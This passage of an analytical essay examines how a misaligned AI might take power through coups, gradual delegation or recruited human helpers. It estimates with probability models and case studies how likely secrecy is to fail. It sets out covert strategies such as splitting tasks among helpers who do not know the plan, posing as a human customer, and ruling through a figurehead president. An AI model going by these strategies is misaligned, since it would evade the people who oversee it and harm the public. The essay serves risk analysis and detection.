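The two can be combined if a leader who already wants more power deploys the machines voluntarily, so that a misaligned AI only has to help. Davidson and colleagues allow that such a coup could succeed at first and that the AI systems could then take power from its leader. A commenter on the forum post *AI-enabled coups* argues that this would be easy because someone who relies on AI to seize a country has to trust it and has few people left who could keep it under control.

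### Delegation without a plot

Leaders might also hand over authority when no AI is trying to get it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how competition could cause this. Once AI makes better and faster decisions than people about investment or suppliers, companies that keep close human oversight fall behind companies that don't. Governments face similar pressure from rival states. Politicians may still pass laws but ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing ones mean.

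In Aghion and Tirole's terms, people would keep formal authority while real authority moved to machines. Nobody would have to deceive a minister or plan a coup, and there might be no single event that anyone could call a takeover attempt. The timing argument is that failed attempts will provide warnings, so it barely applies to a process without attempts.

However, this route doesn't support the substitution objection either. In this account, companies hand decisions to AI because it does the work better than people do, so its influence depends on competence rather than replacing it. If AI systems are still bad at running organizations, companies that delegate to them should lose out to competitors.

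Kulveit and colleagues argue that the change would also weaken people's ability to reverse it. States treat their citizens reasonably well partly because they need them to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Countries that rely on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A state funded by taxes from AI companies and using automated police could ignore them more easily still, and it would have no human officers who could refuse an order.

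Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment include the feedback that worsens it but leave out the feedback that would slow it. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, and he argues that the expectation of powerful AI could cause serious conflict before the technology arrives.

That is a fair criticism of any story in which the public hardly reacts, but Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and organize. They answer that the pressures reinforce each other, because companies that profit from automation can spend the money to influence politics and public opinion. It is hard to predict whether public opposition or these pressures would prove stronger. Opposition seems most likely where people lose something visible, such as a job, and least likely where an official quietly starts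 to accept an AI's drafts.

### Depending on people afterward

However an AI gains power, it still runs on computers that need electricity, cooling and spare parts. If it can't operate power plants or factories itself, people have to keep doing so well enough to supply the computers for years after the takeover.

Davidson told Filan about a military government in Ghana that had won its coup but couldn't run the country effectively. Dissatisfaction became so widespread that the soldiers handed power back to a more democratic government. Force alone hadn't won them the cooperation they needed from people across society.

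Singh's logic would now favor an AI in this position. An engineer who wants to shut down a power station gains little by acting alone and may go to prison. If every engineer expects the others to keep working, all of them may keep working for a ruler they hate. Their cooperation lasts only as long as that expectation, and it can collapse quickly, as it did for the Soviet plotters.

The AI might also avoid ruling openly by governing through a president whom people regarded as legitimate. Most people would then have no reason to stop work. But the AI would have to keep the president's trust, win elections or find an excuse for not holding them, and restrict itself to orders that a legitimate president could give. These requirements would limit how far it could depart from what people want.

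A commenter on *Slightly super persuasion will do* asks what an AI that was supremely persuasive but unable to run civilization would do with its power. Another replies that it would convince everyone that alignment was solved, speed up the deployment of robots that could run civilization, and take over once they were ready. The plan is plausible, and much of it would look like ordinary economic policy. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 if factories made enough of them, so governments and companies would have good reasons to build them anyway.

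The plan would let an AI use people to obtain the competence it lacked, which is the best reply to the view that the gap can't close. It would still take time, because robots that can match people at every task require much more research, and people would have to do most of the early building. The period of visible failure in the timing argument might then come after the AI had gained influence over a government rather than before. Until the robots worked, the staff of a few power stations could still shut the AI down if they understood what was happening and expected their colleagues to join them.

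## How the risk of exposure grows with the number of helpers

An AI that makes up for its own weaknesses by using more people also creates more witnesses. The staff of a power station could shut the AI down only if somebody told them what was going on, and the people it had used would be well placed to do so. Unlike a robot, a person who moves a crate may wonder about it afterward. That person remembers the address, keeps the messages and may mention the job to a sister. Helpers can also expose the AI by accident, for example when police arrest them for something else and look through their phones.

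### The chance that somebody talks

Suppose each helper has the same chance, p, of disclosing the plan, meaning that someone able to stop it learns enough from them to act. If helpers behave independently, one of them stays quiet with probability 1 − p, two of them both stay quiet with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and n of them all stay quiet with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one disclosure is what remains:

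1 − (1 − p)^n

| Helpers | 0.1% risk each | 1% risk each | 5% risk each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 20 | 2% | 18% | 64% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 500 | 39% | 99% | nearly 100% |

As long as the total risk of exposure is small, it grows almost in proportion to the number of helpers. Ten people who each carry a 1% risk of exposing the plan create about the same total risk as 100 who each carry 0.1%.

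Real helpers wouldn't all carry the same risk, and one unreliable helper can matter more than the number of helpers. If 19 helpers each have a 0.1% chance of talking and the twentieth has a 20% chance, the chance that at least one talks is about 22%, nearly all of it from the twentieth. Helpers also influence each other. If they tend to talk or stay silent together, there is less chance that anyone talks than if they decided independently, but a disclosure is likely to reveal more of the plan.

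The risk also depends on how long the secret has to last. If each of 20 helpers has a 1% chance of disclosing it in any month, the chance that at least one does is 18% in the first month and 91% over a year. Exposure is therefore a bigger problem for an AI that needs people to look after a hidden computer than for one that needs a single afternoon's work. It is probably also a bigger problem for a takeover than for an atrocity.

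The risk of exposure also makes it less attractive to hire spare workers, which seemed a cheap way to make the twenty-task plan reliable. The next table adds a 1% chance that each worker gives the plan away.

| Workers for each task | People in total | All tasks get done | Nobody talks | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1% | 82% | 1% |
| 2 | 40 | 44% | 67% | 30% |
| 3 | 60 | 85% | 55% | 47% |
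| 4 | 80 | 97% | 45% | 43% |

Adding a fourth worker to each task makes the task more likely to succeed but the plan less likely to. Even with three workers per task, the plan fails more than half the time. If each worker had a 0.1% risk of exposing the plan, four would again be better than three, and the plan would work about 89% of the time. So a modest budget can replace supervision only if the workers hardly ever talk or know nothing that would expose the plan.

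### Estimates from real secrets

All of these values of p are invented. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate it from history, to show that enormous alleged plots, such as a faked moon landing, would have come to light by now. If N people know a secret and each has a chance p of leaking it in a given year, the model gives the chance that it is out after t years as

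L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Here φ is the chance of at least one leak in a year, which the model uses as a steady rate. For a few hundred people and a small p, the result is almost the same as counting each person once per year in the simpler formula.

Grimes took three secrets that insiders had exposed and assumed that each one's chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time it came out.

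| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Lowest estimate of p per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, a US surveillance program | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% |
| The Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% |
| Unsound forensic evidence at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.025% |

With the lowest figure, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5% chance of a leak. The FBI figure is 60 times higher, and the same equation then allows about 42 people. Grimes's argument about plots with hundreds of thousands of members holds with either figure, but the five-year risk for a plot of 100 people is 0.2% with the lowest figure and 11% with the FBI figure.

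The first version also contained an error, which a reader found within three days. nmrqip (2016) pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that when a group shrank as its members died, Grimes's curves showed a falling chance that the secret had already come out. That chance can't fall, because an exposed secret stays exposed. Grimes (2016) replaced the equation in *Correction* with one that adds up the risk over time. The figures above didn't change, because they assume a group of constant size.

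Another reader, Martin Robbins, objected in the same discussion that three cases with such different results can't establish a general value of p. The journal's editor replied that three estimates are better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest. Both points seem fair, but the objection matters more here because an AI's plan would probably involve dozens or hundreds of people rather than 400,000.

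Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, argues that the estimates of p may be too high, because all three secrets came out and nobody can count the secrets that were never exposed. But Hagen also notes that Grimes counted whole workforces instead of only the people who knew, which makes the estimates too low. If only 300 of the 30,000 people at the National Security Agency had known about PRISM, p would be 100 times as large.

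Hagen also discusses an objection by the philosopher M Dentith, who notes that none of the three whistleblowers was a conspirator. They worked in the institutions concerned and found out what others were doing. Even if all of an AI's helpers are loyal, a landlord or a colleague could likewise notice something and expose the plan. The number of people who could expose a plan is therefore larger than the number of helpers, and much harder to estimate.

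None of these cases is much like an AI hiring strangers. The government employees had careers to protect, and Edward Snowden, who revealed PRISM, took enormous personal risks. Somebody who did one $25 job has little to lose by talking, but may have nothing interesting to reveal. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, which restates Grimes's model, explains that it is also memoryless, so past events don't change the risk. But one news story about a rogue system could make hundreds of an AI's helpers suspicious on the same day.

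### Splitting the work among people who don't know the plan

An AI could try to lower p by telling each helper less. Dentith observes that people can take part in a conspiracy without realizing it, and a helper who knows only that a box went to an office can't reveal what it was for. But dividing the work into smaller pieces usually requires more people, and somebody has to connect the pieces.

Dividing work among more helpers reduces the risk of exposure only if each person's risk falls by a larger factor than the number of people rises. If five helpers know the whole plan and each has a 2% chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one does is about 10%. If the AI instead uses 50 unwitting helpers with a 0.1% chance each, the total falls to about 5%. At 0.2% each, it would stay at about 10%.

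A larger group is harder to coordinate. Five people working in sequence have to hand over work four times, and 50 people have to do so 49 times. If each handover succeeds 99% of the time, the chance that all of them succeed is 96% for the small group and 61% for the large one. When the risk of exposure is included, the plan with five informed helpers works about 87% of the time, and the plan with 50 unwitting helpers about 58%.

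If 99.9% of handovers go right, the two come out about even, at roughly 90%. On these invented numbers, keeping helpers ignorant of the plan for secrecy is worthwhile only for an AI that already coordinates people extremely well. The calculation also leaves out an advantage of the informed group, whose members can settle problems among themselves. Helpers who don't know the plan have to bring every problem to the AI or guess.

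This is a problem for the substitution objection, because the helpers who are easiest to recruit through deception alone leave the AI with the most organizing to do.

### Saboteurs recruited through messaging apps

Russia's recent sabotage campaign in Europe is the closest human comparison to an AI without a body, because Russia had to get strangers to act in places where it had few officers of its own. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, European countries expelled around half of the Russian intelligence officers working there under diplomatic cover. Russia then turned to low-level recruits found through Telegram and similar networks, according to court records and security sources cited by the European Broadcasting Union. The Kremlin denies any connection with the campaign.

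*Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high* (Cole, 2026) reports an estimate by the risk firm Dragonfly that Russian officers personally carried out 64% of incidents before 2022 and fewer than 10% since 2024.

The published tallies differ because they count different things. An Associated Press investigation, republished by Insurance Journal (2025), lists 145 incidents, from vandalism to cyberattacks, that Western officials link to Russia, its proxies or its ally Belarus. *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), an update by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism and the think tank GLOBSEC, counts 151 attacks and plots between February 2022 and February 2026. Dragonfly counts over 800 incidents, but includes everything potentially linked to Russia, and stray military drones make up more than a third of this year's incidents.

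Most of the jobs were crude. According to *Russia's Crime Terror Nexus*, an account of the first ICCT and GLOBSEC report, saboteurs carried out 89 of the 110 incidents known at that point, mostly arson or vandalism, and the authorities foiled the other 21. That completion rate of 81% is close to the 80% assumed for each helper in the twenty-task plan. But it leaves out recruits who took the money and did nothing, since nobody would have recorded an incident. It also doesn't measure damage, which the Associated Press found was minimal for most known acts.

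Arrests per incident vary widely by country. Between January 2022 and August 2026, Dragonfly counted 89 arrests across 100 incidents in the Baltic states, but only 69 across 210 incidents in Germany, France and Britain. Finland and Bulgaria had 24 incidents each and no arrests. Part of the gap comes from the mix of incidents, because those involving drones, ships and hacking have not led to arrests. Some authorities also pursue suspects more actively than others. These figures don't show how likely a saboteur is to be caught, since one incident can lead to several arrests and nobody knows how many people took part.

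The ICCT update describes 172 identified perpetrators. About 95% had no formal affiliation with Russian intelligence, and money was the main motive. Even among the 26 with clear pro-Kremlin views, most accepted payment. Some recruits, especially younger ones, didn't know who the client was. Around 90% of the perpetrators acted with at least one other person, so most had at least one witness.

Arrests haven't ended the campaign. The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026) summarizes a paper by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), which found that in the year to September 2026, arson attacks rose from seven to 14 and incidents with explosives from four to 11. The IISS also concludes that sabotage hasn't significantly reduced military aid to Ukraine. European defense spending grew by about 12% in 2024 and again in 2025.

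Remote recruitment can therefore produce a steady supply of fires without the political result the recruiter wants. This is decent evidence for the weakest version of the substitution objection, in which people carry out single physical tasks, but only weak evidence for the stronger versions.

### What a state has that an AI may not

Besides money and the ability to persuade people, Russia has criminal contacts and professional officers in a country where European police can't reach them. The Associated Press describes officers who work through recruiters, who assign tasks to the people on the ground. The IISS found that intelligence officers still do the work themselves for high-priority targets. A large, experienced organization therefore provides much of what the saboteurs lack, and the AI in the substitution objection is supposed to manage without one.

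Russia's intelligence service can also carry on after police arrest a saboteur, whereas a developer that traces a plot to its own model can switch the model off, unless the model has copied itself elsewhere. Even failed plots have some value to Russia because they take up investigators' time. The head of one large European intelligence service told the Associated Press that the agency now spends as much time investigating Russian interference as it does on terrorism. An AI that needs twenty tasks to succeed gains much less from this kind of distraction.

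The comparison might understate what an AI could do in one respect, because an AI, unlike a team of recruiters, can talk to thousands of candidates at once. But more recruits make more mistakes. RUSI's *How Low-Skill Russian Sabotage Drives High-Stakes Outcomes* warns that relying on amateurs risks unintended escalation because operations go wrong. A helper's mistake could similarly turn a minor errand for an AI into a fire that prompts a major police investigation.

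### Screening job listings

Screening might expose some recruitment before any helper says anything. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules to detect signs of abuse, such as requests to create accounts, and applied them to the 303 RentAHuman listings they had collected. The rules flagged 52 listings, 51 of which the researchers had judged to be abusive.

That is a good result for rules any marketplace could adopt cheaply, but probably too optimistic. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote the rules after sorting the same listings by hand, and didn't test them on new ones. Their breakdown of abuse by type also adds up to only 35 listings, although they give a total of 51. The rules detect suspicious jobs, so they wouldn't flag an ordinary-looking job that was part of a harmful plan.

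Flagging a listing also doesn't reveal whether an AI posted it. The site labeled 300 of the 303 listings as posted by a human, so a worker who became suspicious would naturally report a person. Mehta and Deshkumar want marketplaces to disclose what kind of customer is hiring, which would help workers and make it easier for investigators to recognize an AI's failed attempts.

### Whether failed recruitment would count as a warning shot

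The timing argument might still hold if recruiting people exposes an AI. A system that can't seize power alone would have to approach people, and some of them would report it, which would warn the world. The reports could come from people who refused as well as from helpers. Hagen quotes researchers on accounting fraud who similarly say that somebody "who has been approached to join" a conspiracy may report it.

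People who refuse could easily be a larger risk than the helpers. If an AI needs 20 helpers and only one person in 100 agrees, 1,980 people will refuse. If each of them has a 0.1% chance of reporting the approach, the chance of at least one report is 86%, compared with 18% from 20 helpers who each have a 1% chance of reporting it. If one person in ten agrees, only 180 people refuse, and the chance of a report from them falls to 16%. Better persuasion therefore reduces the risk of exposure a lot, even though it did little for the quality of the work. The published tallies of Russian sabotage count incidents and perpetrators, not refusals, so they don't show how often people report such offers.

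But a report is a warning shot only if somebody traces it to an AI. Suppose investigators trace one report in ten. In the example with 1,980 refusals, the chance that anyone, including the helpers, reports anything is 89%, but the chance that a report is traced to an AI is only about 20%.

If ten AI systems each tried a plan like this, the chance that investigators traced at least one report to an AI would be about 89%. Failed recruitment is therefore a more dependable warning when many weak systems act rashly than when a single careful one acts once. The 89% figure assumes that the ten cases are independent. If investigators miss the first case because nobody thinks to suspect an AI, they will probably miss the other nine for the same reason.

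The risk that a helper will expose an AI depends on how the AI approaches people. Someone whose usual chatbot asks them to rent an office in secret knows that the request came from an AI and can show the conversation to others. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer may be able to check that conversation against its own records. An AI that poses as a human customer leaves much less evidence that an AI was involved. Even if the police trace the request to an AI, they may conclude that its user told it to make the request.

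Europe's experience with sabotage suggests that tracing those responsible can be slow even when there is an obvious suspect. ICCT and GLOBSEC added 41 incidents in their update, 29 of which had happened before the new monitoring period, and many such cases become public only when an investigation ends. Germany recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, but the authorities rarely identified the perpetrators. Investigators of an AI's plot would have less to start with, because few of them would suspect a misaligned AI.

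A warning can also arrive too late. Hagen, following the philosopher David Coady, points out that many conspiracies need to stay secret only until they achieve their purpose. Even when information is available, it does not always cause alarm. Researchers published articles about the Tuskegee study in medical journals for years before a whistleblower brought it to public attention.

Institutions can get better at detection. British police now train front-line officers to notice crimes that a foreign state may have ordered. In one case, a trainee detective flagged a warehouse fire in London after realizing that the business had Ukrainian owners and stored communications equipment used by the military. Police then established that Russian intelligence had organized the attack. The detective recognized the pattern because Russia's aims were well known. If an AI arranged a fire at a warehouse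 full of computer parts, police might not know its aims and could treat the fire as routine.
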